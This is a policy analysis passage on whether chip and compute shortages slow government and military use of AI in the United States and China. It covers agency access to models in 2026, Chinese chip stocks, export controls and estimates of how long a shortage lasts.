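The NSA's use of Mythos shows how quickly an agency can adopt a model when hardware is no obstacle. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first limited it to around 40 organisations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using it by April 19, despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic.

Two days later another Axios report found that CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect American networks, did not have access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, and nobody cited a chip shortage as the reason. The administration had spent a year cutting CISA's capacity, though it was unclear whether the cuts had slowed the agency down. Both agencies were dealing with the same company and model in the same month, so the amount of computing in the country cannot explain the difference in access.

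The NSA's position also worsened in June, when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic that made the company pull back its most advanced models. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. More chips would not have restored access for the teams that were cut off, which may have been using the model to look for weaknesses in the government's own classified systems.

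#### A White House decision about Anthropic's chips

Compute did influence one political decision. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its rivals and that its new supply deals would take time to help. This resembles the kind of allocation described in the previous section, because the government used its influence, without a priority order, to limit Anthropic's other customers while a government agency was using the same model.

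Compute was only part of the White House's reason for opposing the expansion. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* also cites security concerns, which a breach involving the model had made worse. Anthropic later expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations, so any limit on its chips did not delay the expansion for long.

#### The Pentagon's move off Anthropic

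After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon set out to remove the company's models from all classified systems. This was its largest change of models in 2026, and it had little to do with chips. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 10. The Maven targeting system had switched months earlier.

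The Pentagon's change of AI suppliers is mild evidence against a severe shortage there. The department moved a large share of its classified AI work to other suppliers in about half a year, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described the transition as "great". He also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than either. So at least some newer versions of ChatGPT had reached military users four months after the Times described the shortage. Michael did not say which versions, and as a senior Pentagon official he has an interest in presenting the change as a success.

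#### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, runs outside the classified cloud, so a shortage of classified chips cannot explain its problems. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there only on August 31.

In September, one official complained of getting as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features in GenAI.mil, which had no interface for other software to call the models, did not let the official build agents, and could not work inside an email inbox.

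One anonymous complaint is weak evidence. A military task force was already teaching sailors to build agents in July, so some users may have had more access to them than others. Still, a twelvefold difference in speed is larger than most plausible gains from giving the same official more chips. Compute could be a hidden cause if the Pentagon held back agents because they use so many tokens, but nobody has reported that.

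Commands also need money for software that puts a model to use. Lackey points out that they usually buy such software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and that the Iran war had drained those accounts. The White House's $87.6 billion emergency request in June had no dedicated line for such software. Lackey's employer, Onebrief, sells military planning software and would benefit from such a line, but its competitors face the same budget problem.

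### Release dates and government use

The table compares each model's release date with what is known about its government use. The third row applies the Times report to GPT-5.5, the main OpenAI model released that spring, although the newspaper did not name a version.

| Model and user | Starting date | Government use | Delay | How much compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, NSA | Released April 2026 | In use by April 19 | Under three weeks | Little or none, because the model also runs on older chips |
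| Mythos Preview, CISA | Released April 2026 | No access on April 21 | End date unknown | None reported |
| Newest ChatGPT, CIA classified networks | GPT-5.5 released April 2026 | Not available in May | About a month or more | Most, perhaps all |
| Newest ChatGPT, NSA classified networks | GPT-5.5 released April 2026 | Not available in May | About a month or more | Part, because the NSA also lacked a contract |
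| Newer ChatGPT versions, Maven | Released 2026, exact version unknown | Seen by users by September 10 | Unknown | Unknown, because the Pentagon was also changing suppliers |
| Mythos 5, parts of the NSA | Released June 2026 | Lost in June | Access withdrawn | None |
| ChatGPT and Grok, GenAI.mil | Portal in use by December 2025 | Added August 31, 2026 | Over eight months after the portal opened | Classified chips explain none |

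Compute was clearly the main obstacle only for the CIA, though it also affected the NSA. In the other cases, as far as outsiders can tell, the delay came from a contract, a White House decision or an agency's own arrangements. The table includes only episodes that reached the press. Officials are more likely to leak a dispute with a famous company than a queue for servers, so the table may understate how often agencies ran short of chips.

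It also compares delays that are easy to undo with delays that are hard to undo. The White House could restore the NSA's access to Mythos 5 with a new decision, and OpenAI could sign a contract with the agency in an afternoon. An agency without a liquid-cooled, accredited hall has to wait for construction and inspection, and may fall behind again when the next model needs different hardware. Even if compute caused only a few of the delays in 2026, those few may last the longest.

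## China's position under chip export controls

China has a nationwide shortage of AI chips because the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to Chinese buyers since October 2022. American intelligence agencies also ran short in 2026, but that was because suitable chips were in the wrong buildings. Estimating how much China's shortage limits the People's Liberation Army (PLA) takes the same steps as for the American military, but the data are much weaker.

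### How many chips China has

In the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up every way in which Chinese firms had obtained computing power by about the end of 2025:

| Source | H100e, median | 90 percent range | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Huawei, about 701,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia's H20, about 224,000 |
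| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Data centers in Southeast Asia |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

About 1.8 million H100e of this total were in China, equal to 15 to 20 percent of the American operating stock at the time and just over a third of what Google owned.

An official figure is close to this estimate. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. Chinese statistics usually count operations on 16-bit numbers, and an H100 performs just under one petaflop of those, so the figure would equal about 1.6 million H100e.

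In ChinaTalk's second article, Nick Corvino used the work China's chips do to estimate how many it had acquired. He estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses kept 237,000 H100e running continuously. Assuming that chips serving users are busy 55 percent of the time, this work takes 431,000 H100e, and training takes about 128,000 more. He then assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China had acquired were working at any moment, which gave a total of 2.8 million H100e.

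The match with Zakaria's total is weaker support than it looks, because the result of Corvino's method depends heavily on what share of the chips were working. The method would give 5.6 million if the share were 10 percent and 1.9 million if it were 30 percent.

Chip smuggling is hard to measure. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. A single case can change such estimates considerably. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors described a plot to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

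Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The amount China rents abroad is even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is the world's entire rental market, calculated by taking the 20 million H100e sold and subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the computing reserved for leading American laboratories. Chinese firms cannot be using all of that market, but the customer records that would show their share are private.

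Domestic production is the best guide to China's position in 2026. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. If Nvidia supplies 60 percent of the roughly 30 million H100e sold worldwide in 2026, Huawei will add at most about 720,000. If other Chinese manufacturers add 200,000 and smugglers add 300,000, both guesses based on 2025, the stock inside China would reach about 3 million, roughly a tenth of the American stock.

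Chinese sites are also smaller. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

### Why memory matters so much

H100e doesn't include memory, so it can be a very inaccurate measure of how well China's chips run models. Advanced AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor.

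Arithmetic speed alone can be a misleading measure of China's H20 chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below an American limit on arithmetic speed, and it has 15 percent of the H100's. But it reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving models. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s.

The difference is large for agents that keep returning to the same long input. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, which leaves room for the caches of about 59 requests of 128,000 tokens each. A GB200 rack has room for about 2,900. Both take about 24 milliseconds to read their full memory, so the rack can generate as much text as about 48 servers, or 385 H20s. By this idealised calculation, China's H20s could match the output of 3,900 GB200 racks,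 three times the number implied by their H100e count.

The result reverses when the model must first read new documents, because reading speed depends on how fast the chips do arithmetic. At rated speeds, a GB200 rack reads 128,000 new tokens in less than a tenth of a second, while the H20 server takes about 26 seconds. An intelligence agency that used 116 GB200 racks to study its most promising intercepts would need about 280,000 H20s for the same job, nearly a fifth of all those China bought.

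A chip can also have the opposite weakness, too little memory for its arithmetic speed. Suppose a Chinese manufacturer matched the H100's arithmetic speed but could fit only half its memory, 40 gigabytes. Each chip would count as a full H100e. But a server with eight of them would have 320 gigabytes, too little for Kimi K2.6's weights alone, so an operator would have to split the model across servers and pass data over the slower links between them.

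Chinese manufacturers have reason to economise on memory. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. That ratio could fall even if Huawei's production rose, because Nvidia's would be growing quickly.

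### Rules on buying and renting

The United States loosened its chip export policy toward China in January 2026 and tightened it again in November. The January rule allowed case-by-case sales of chips such as the H200, one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It capped total shipments to China at half of equivalent shipments to American users (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). Exporters also had to confirm that no banned military user would get access, even remotely (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

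The ban on military users would probably have little effect by itself. If a Chinese internet company bought 10,000 H200s and moved its chatbot onto them from Huawei chips, it could sell the Huawei chips to the PLA without breaking the licence. In any case, Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

#### The remote-access rule

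Chinese firms could rent chips abroad that they could not import. In May the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to foreign units of Chinese companies, according to Quartz (2026). Chinese firms could still rent chips in data centers owned by other companies.

Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Existing data centers that provide this much have until February 17, 2027, to obtain one. The rule also restricts chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

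"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation:

**H100s allowed = 12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) = about 758**

That equals about four GB200 racks for each data center or group of linked data centers. Four racks are of little use for training a leading model, but they can run one. With a model the size of Kimi K3, they could handle over 800 agent sessions at once. A Chinese firm could in principle rent four racks at each of 30 unconnected sites and serve 25,000 sessions, provided those sites had no other Chinese customers. The rule therefore restricts developing new models more than running existing ones.

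The reported effects so far are mostly on model development. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to anonymous sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Total loss is the worst case, but the forecast suggests that Moonshot makes heavy use of rented overseas chips to build models, which Zakaria had thought impractical on a large scale because of the distance.

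Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has already missed its November date for GLM-5.5. One source partly blamed American companies' success in blocking distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could push the release into 2027. These delays would affect when China gets a capability as well as how many copies of a model it can run, so chip controls don't work only by limiting how it allocates compute.

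Moonshot has also dropped a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026). At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour, that sum would rent about 2,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 33 racks, for a year. The chips remain in use elsewhere. Asian data centers have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of a B300 fell 7 percent in less than a month.

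#### The defence bill

Congress may soon put much of this policy into law. Faisal describes three measures that House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence policy bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
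- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the Dutch and Japanese machines that China needs to make its own chips.

Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, endorsed the chip measures for the defense bill on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by December 4.

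The first measure would have little immediate effect, because Washington doesn't currently license Blackwell sales to China. It would mainly prevent a president from allowing those sales as a concession in negotiations. The MATCH Act could matter more in the long run, since Chinese manufacturers already supply half of the computing power in China.

### What works in China's favour

Chinese developers have learned to do more with each chip. Z.AI says that GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that it released in November, matches models three or four times its size. At half a byte each, the weights take up 375 gigabytes and fit into a single H20 server with room to spare. A model with 3 trillion weights would fill two such servers with its weights alone.

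Open weights help the PLA because it can run a model on its own isolated machines without the developer's permission. American agencies spent much of 2026 negotiating for similar freedom. But anyone can download the same weights, so an efficient Chinese model also lets the United States run more copies, and on far more chips. Such a model brings China closer to running enough copies for a given mission, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the two countries.

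China has a clearer advantage in electricity. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. Even if each of the 1.8 million H100e in China drew 3 kilowatts, about twice what an H100 draws before cooling, the whole stock would use less than half a percent of that. Huawei can therefore make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Huawei's largest system needed more than twice as much electricity per operation as a GB200 rack. The extra consumption is a minor handicap in Inner Mongolia, though it would be a serious one in Virginia. But abundant power cannot make up for a shortage of memory, because every additional chip also needs HBM.

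#### Can Beijing direct the chips?

China's government has more legal power over private computing than the US government does. Its 2010 defence mobilisation law lets it requisition civilian facilities and materials in an emergency, whereas an American president would probably need a new law to seize a data centre.

Beijing has also tried to organise computing nationally in peacetime. In 2022 it launched the East Data, West Computing programme, which steers data centres toward eight hubs, several in western regions with cheap power. The longer-term aim is a network that can send work to whichever site has free capacity. If the network worked, an official could quickly find spare chips for a military job without shutting down anyone's service.

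Reuters reported in 2025 that many of China's new data centers ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that Beijing hoped to connect public computing nationwide by 2028. Local governments had built sites before they had customers, often with different kinds of chips that do not work well together. Idle capacity is useful to a military only if it can run the models the military needs. A data center in Gansu with older chips, for example, may be idle because it cannot run a large model.

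The state can also direct firms in ways that reduce their computing power. In 2025, to support domestic chipmakers, regulators told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips made for China. This is strong evidence that companies obey such orders, but it is little help in judging whether officials would allocate scarce chips well.

#### What PLA purchases show

Procurement notices show that the PLA wants language models. Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen, Alibaba's competing model. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. The researchers were describing their own system, and its assessments may be fast but poor.

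Tenders are poor evidence of how much compute the PLA uses. A tender for a server with DeepSeek installed may not show whether it will serve 50 officers or a whole command, and the PLA does not publish its most sensitive contracts. ChinaTalk notes that military AI leaves almost no public trace. Corvino guessed that government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems together account for 45,000 H100 equivalents running continuously, the estimate he trusted least.

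Surveillance probably accounts for much of that. China has 600 to 700 million cameras, and C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the use of restricted chips to monitor religious and ethnic minorities and political dissidents. The police may therefore be the PLA's strongest rival for chips inside the state, and a government that fears unrest during a war might not give the military priority.

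### Would fewer chips slow the PLA?

Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls limit how many copies of a model China can run, even when Chinese models catch up. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* made an early version of this argument, pointing to China's "stubborn compute bottlenecks in inference scaling" despite DeepSeek's success. On this view, even with an excellent model, the PLA would have to choose between using it to read more intercepts and using it to support more engineers.

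Critics answer that an army needs only a small share of any large country's chips. They argue that Beijing would give the PLA the chips it asked for, and that the controls would mainly hurt Chinese companies, their customers and university researchers.

The mission estimates used earlier for the United States allow a rough test. They assumed an agency that intercepts 10 billion messages a day, ten military headquarters, 10,000 weapons engineers and 100,000 computer networks. Each GB200 rack counts as about 180 H100e, or 0.01 percent of the 1.8 million in China:

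| Mission | GB200 racks | Share of China's stock, if its chips do equally well per H100e | Share if they do a sixteenth as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, with a strict filter | 134–188 | 1.3–1.9% | 21–30% |
| Planning | 230 | 2.3% | 37% |
| Design | 60–500 | 0.6–5% | 10–80% |
| Cyber attack | 4 | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| Cyber defence | 290 | 2.9% | 46% |
| All of the above | about 720–1,210 | 7–12% | 115–194% |
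| Intelligence, studying every message | 11,600 | 116% | over 1,800% |

The last column is based on Nvidia's DeepSeek V4 Pro figures, in which the GB300 ran about 16 times as many agents per H100e as the older H200. It probably understates China's share, because Nvidia has an interest in selling new chips and Chinese engineers would choose smaller models and tune them for the hardware they have. The equal-performance column probably overstates China's share for fresh documents, as the H20 calculation showed. The true shares most likely fall between the two columns and vary by mission.

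For cyber attacks, the critics are right under either assumption. Even at a sixteenth of the performance, attacking 100,000 networks would occupy less than 1 percent of China's chips for a year. Export controls could make that few chips scarce only if they left China without a working AI industry.

Supporters of the controls have the better case on intelligence. China has enough chips to filter its intercepts strictly, but studying every message closely would take more chips than the whole country has. The United States could do it with about a fifth of its Blackwell racks. Chinese analysts could still use AI under the controls, but they would have to discard more material unread, including some that matters.

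Planning, design and cyber defence depend on how much Beijing is willing to take from everyone else:

**national stock needed = chips the missions use ÷ share the state will give them**

Running all the missions with a strict filter would take a total of 130,000 to 218,000 H100e in the equal-performance case. If Beijing gave the military 10 percent of China's chips in peacetime, this would require a national stock of 1.3 to 2.2 million H100e. China had about 1.8 million at the end of 2025, so it may be close to a shortage that affects military programmes. A shortage would be less likely in a war, because if the military's share rose to 25 percent, a national stock of 520,000 to 870,000 H100e would be enough. If China's chips perform much worse than their H100e ratings imply, even the wartime share might not cover all the missions.

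Corvino estimates that four fifths of China's chips are idle at any moment, counting chips in transit, chips in unfinished data centers and chips waiting for the next training run. If he is right, the PLA could take 12 percent without displacing other users, which seems to support the critics. However, the PLA could not immediately use the chips in transit or in unfinished data centers.

Both sides tend to overlook rented chips. The PLA is unlikely to send secrets to an American-supplied data center in Malaysia, so it gains little directly from the million H100e that China rents abroad. But Chinese companies that rent abroad leave more chips at home for others. If the November rule sends their work back to China, it could add demand equal to more than half of the domestic stock. Civilian users would feel the shortage first, as the critics predict, and they would also start competing with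 the PLA for the same chips.

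## How long a shortage would delay military gains

A chip shortage holds a military back only until its capacity catches up with its needs. Suppose a state can run a fraction f of the copies it wants on the capability date, and the number it can run grows g-fold a year. After t years it can run f × gᵗ of what it wanted. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for t gives the delay:

**delay in years = ln(1 ÷ f) ÷ ln(g)**

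To study 10 billion intercepted messages a day closely, an agency would need about 11,600 GB200 racks. An agency with 116 racks has 1 percent of that capacity (f = 1 percent). If its capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, it will have enough in ln(100) ÷ ln(3.4) = 4.61 ÷ 1.22 = 3.8 years.

A government that gave the agency ten times as many racks on the first day would raise f to 10 percent and halve the delay to 1.9 years. At this growth rate, a tenfold reallocation saves 1.9 years whenever the shortage is tenfold or more. For example, it would cut the wait from 5.6 years to 3.8 for an agency that starts with a thousandth of the racks it needs.

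The logarithm also reduces the effect of errors in f on the delay. If an estimate of f is wrong by a factor of nine, which would be typical for a product of four uncertain terms, the delay changes by 1.8 years.

### How fast capacity grows

The 3.4-fold rate comes from Epoch AI. The world's AI computing power was growing 3.4-fold a year and the speed of its chips' memory 4.1-fold, and in the long run the slower trend limits growth. Growth could be faster for a while for agents with long inputs, because memory speed limits them more, but the difference was minimal when Epoch AI modelled short and long inputs separately. The rate applies to a model of fixed size with inputs of fixed length.

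Later figures are both above and below that figure. Li measured 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agent work over one year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that buyers add each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If purchases keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and some buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

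| Yearly growth | Delay at f = 50% | Delay at f = 10% | Delay at f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (recent chip purchases) | 9 months | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3.4-fold (modelled inference capacity) | 7 months | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 4.6-fold (measured capacity for agent work) | 5 months | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |

The length of the delay depends on how fast the military's own computing power grows, rather than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so a determined buyer can outpace the average. A ministry with a fixed set of racks adds no hardware. Secure government clouds tend to grow in steps, such as adding nothing for two years and then opening a new building, so their construction schedules are a better guide to the delay than the formula.

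The electricity required is another reason to doubt the longest delays in the table. About 40 million H100e should be running at the turn of the year. A hundredfold increase would mean 4 billion, which would draw around 3,300 gigawatts in GB200 racks, before cooling. China's electricity output in 2024 averaged about 1,100 gigawatts. Even if future chips needed only a quarter of the power, they would draw more than 800 gigawatts. More chips alone are therefore unlikely to close a hundredfold gap within four years. The agency would need a larger share of the chips, or models that do the same work with less computing.

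### The falling cost of a task

Models that match earlier ones at lower cost are arriving quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. It fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

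An agency with a fixed budget could then do 13 times as much work of the same difficulty each year as it did the year before. With g = 13, the formula gives a delay of 1.8 years at f = 1 percent, or 0.9 years if the agency's budget rises tenfold on the first day.

The cost of running a model at a given level of capability falls fastest right after a model first reaches that level. Roodman and Bye found that it fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at the start and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily in between, costs fall nearly 40-fold in the first year and about ninefold in the second. A hundredfold shortage would then end after 1.4 years, and a tenfold one after seven months. These may be better estimates than those based on the average rate, because a military shortage begins when a model first reaches the capability.

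Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely from test to test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a five- to tenfold decline a year, which gives a delay of 2.0 to 2.9 years at f = 1 percent. It also cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another, which would give delays of 1.4 and 3.9 years.

Tests may also overstate what small, cheap models can do. Developers often make small models by distilling larger ones, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that such models do disproportionately well on tests and seem more brittle in other uses. A small model that matches a large one on exam questions could still miss an occasional important message. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as general agents.

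#### Why the rates can't be multiplied

Multiplying the 3.4-fold annual growth in capacity by the 13-fold annual fall in cost would overstate how quickly the shortage ends, because it counts better chips twice: they raise capacity and also make each task cheaper. The product is 44-fold a year, which would end the hundredfold shortage in 1.2 years. Prices can also fall for commercial reasons. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, and a lower premium doesn't let any chip do more work.

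For a military that holds a constant share of the world's chips, the right combination is:

**growth in tasks = growth in capacity × fall in computing per task**

Epoch AI finds that AI chips deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 to remove this improvement leaves 8.7, and multiplying by 3.4 gives 30-fold annual growth and a delay of 1.4 years. That delay is still too short, because the 8.7 includes the effect of falling profit margins. Assuming instead that better models and software cut the computing needed per task threefold a year, growth is about tenfold a year and the delay is 2.0 years.

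If an agency has only a hundredth of the compute it needs to use a fixed capability, the shortage would probably last between one and a half and three years, provided the agency keeps its share of the chips and adopts models that need less compute as they appear. It would last longer if the agency has to get each new model approved for classified networks.

### The cost of the first copies

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason to expect f to be small at first. Developers increasingly make models more capable by using more compute for each answer. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference with every task. The first AI system able to do an expert's work might therefore cost at least as much to run as the expert costs to employ, and its owner could afford few copies. Estimates of hundreds of millions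 of copies on the first day depend on copies being cheap to run.

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, noted that developers can also use the extra computing inside the laboratory, as part of training the next model. The released model may then need little computing to run. A shortage would therefore follow when the capability arrives only if the long computation has to be repeated for each use.

In a later essay, Ord argued that training can't easily replace this spending. In OpenAI's published chart for its o1 model, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the inference gain would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, because the chart has few points and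 no numbers on its horizontal axis, and training methods have probably improved a lot since.

Its larger disagreement with Ord is about how long high running costs last. If a task costs $50,000 when a model first manages it and the cost falls tenfold each year, the task will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Part of the saving comes from shorter answers. Reaching 27 percent on FrontierMath took about 43 million output tokens with a small OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

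Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that a high bill may only mean the task was large. A model that works for a week will use more tokens than one that works for an hour, just as a person would be paid for more hours. On this view, the relevant figure is the model's cost as a share of the cost of a person doing the same task.

The 2026 cyber tests allow that comparison, with mixed results. Claude Mythos Preview's first successes against a small network in April cost about as much as a human expert, which fits Ord's prediction fairly well. But GPT-6 Astra, the first model to break into the much harder Zero Energy network, typically needed only $429, enough to pay for two to three and a half hours of an expert's time at April's rates.

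Software work doesn't fit the prediction either, since GPT-5 already cost far less than an engineer for the same work in 2025. The best models of 2026 are therefore not generally more expensive than people on tasks they can do. However, this comparison covers only software and cyber work, where tests are plentiful.

Copies of a model can cost less than people and still be scarce if a military wants a million of them. A model the size of Kimi K3 does a quarter to a ninth as much work per rack as the smaller Kimi K2.6. If an agency's task needs the larger model, f is four to nine times smaller, and 3.4-fold annual growth takes another 1.1 to 1.8 years to make up the difference.

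### When rivals advance too

The main objection to treating compute as the limit on military gains is that a shortage would end on its own. Within a year or two, a model that needs less compute will do whatever a model can do today, so a ministry that can't run enough copies only has to wait.

The usual reply is that the agency's rivals won't wait. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise about 25 points during a delay of 1.8 years. That is slightly more than the gap between o1-mini, a leading model of September 2024, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. By the time an agency had all the copies it originally wanted, its opponent might be using a much better model.

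Using the most capable model is expensive. GPT-5.5 scored 8 points above Kimi K2.6, a lead worth about seven months at the usual pace, but cost 7.5 times as much per output token. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin and that Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 takes a little under four times as much computing per token. An agency that ran GPT-5.5 on its own chips would gain the seven-month lead in ability but, at 3.4-fold annual growth, would reach a given number of copies about 13 months later than with Kimi.

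If the computing that a military wants grows h-fold a year, because it keeps moving to larger models, the formula becomes:

**delay in years = ln(1 ÷ f) ÷ ln(g ÷ h)**

Here g has to be the growth in capacity, since the 13-fold fall in cost applies only to abilities that stand still.

| Yearly growth in need | Delay at f = 10% | Delay at f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
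| 2-fold | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 3.4-fold or more | No end | No end |

Nobody has measured h for a military. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running leading models on standard tests stayed flat or rose over time, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. This suggests that h is 1 or above.

How much this reply matters depends on whether an opponent can raise the standard. A model that translates intercepted messages well today will still translate them well in 2028, whatever models the other side has bought. The standard for bulk reading, which needs the most hardware, is therefore mostly fixed, and falling costs help it most. In cyber operations, attackers and defenders have to keep up with each other, but an attack takes so little computing that a state can run the newest model anyway. The reply is strongest for planning and for guarding large numbers of networks,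 where the opponent's skill matters and thousands of copies of a model have to run at once.

#### Two states with the same model

The formula also gives the lag between two states. If one state has a tenth of the other's chips, assigns the same share of them to its military and runs the same model, it reaches the other's present number of copies after ln(10) ÷ ln(g) years.

China's stock of about 3 million H100e at the end of 2026 is roughly a tenth of the American one. By a rough estimate, it has grown about 1.7-fold in a year. At that rate, China would need 4.3 years to run as many copies of a model as the United States can today if it relied only on adding chips, or 1.4 years if software also cut the computing needed per task by two-thirds each year. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, only six to seven months behind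 the best closed models in cyber ability.

China thus probably lags the United States by longer in how many copies of an AI model it can run than in how capable its models are, at least in this one field. The shortage of copies would delay the Chinese military only in work that needs as many copies as the United States can run. Cyber attacks, for example, need only a few racks of servers.

### When extra copies add nothing

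A second objection is that people, data, testing, secure buildings or factories may run out before chips do. Each finished piece of work has to pass through every stage, so the slowest one sets the total:

**finished work = the smallest of (work the copies can do, work people can check, material available, results that forces or factories can use)**

Suppose an agency runs copies of an AI model that can draft 500 assessments a day. Its 100 reviewers can each check 20 a day, and its sources supply enough material for 6,000 a day.

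| Change | Drafts per day | Checks per day | Limit from material | Finished per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 500 |
| Three times the reviewers | 500 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 500 |
| Ten times the copies | 5,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Both changes | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
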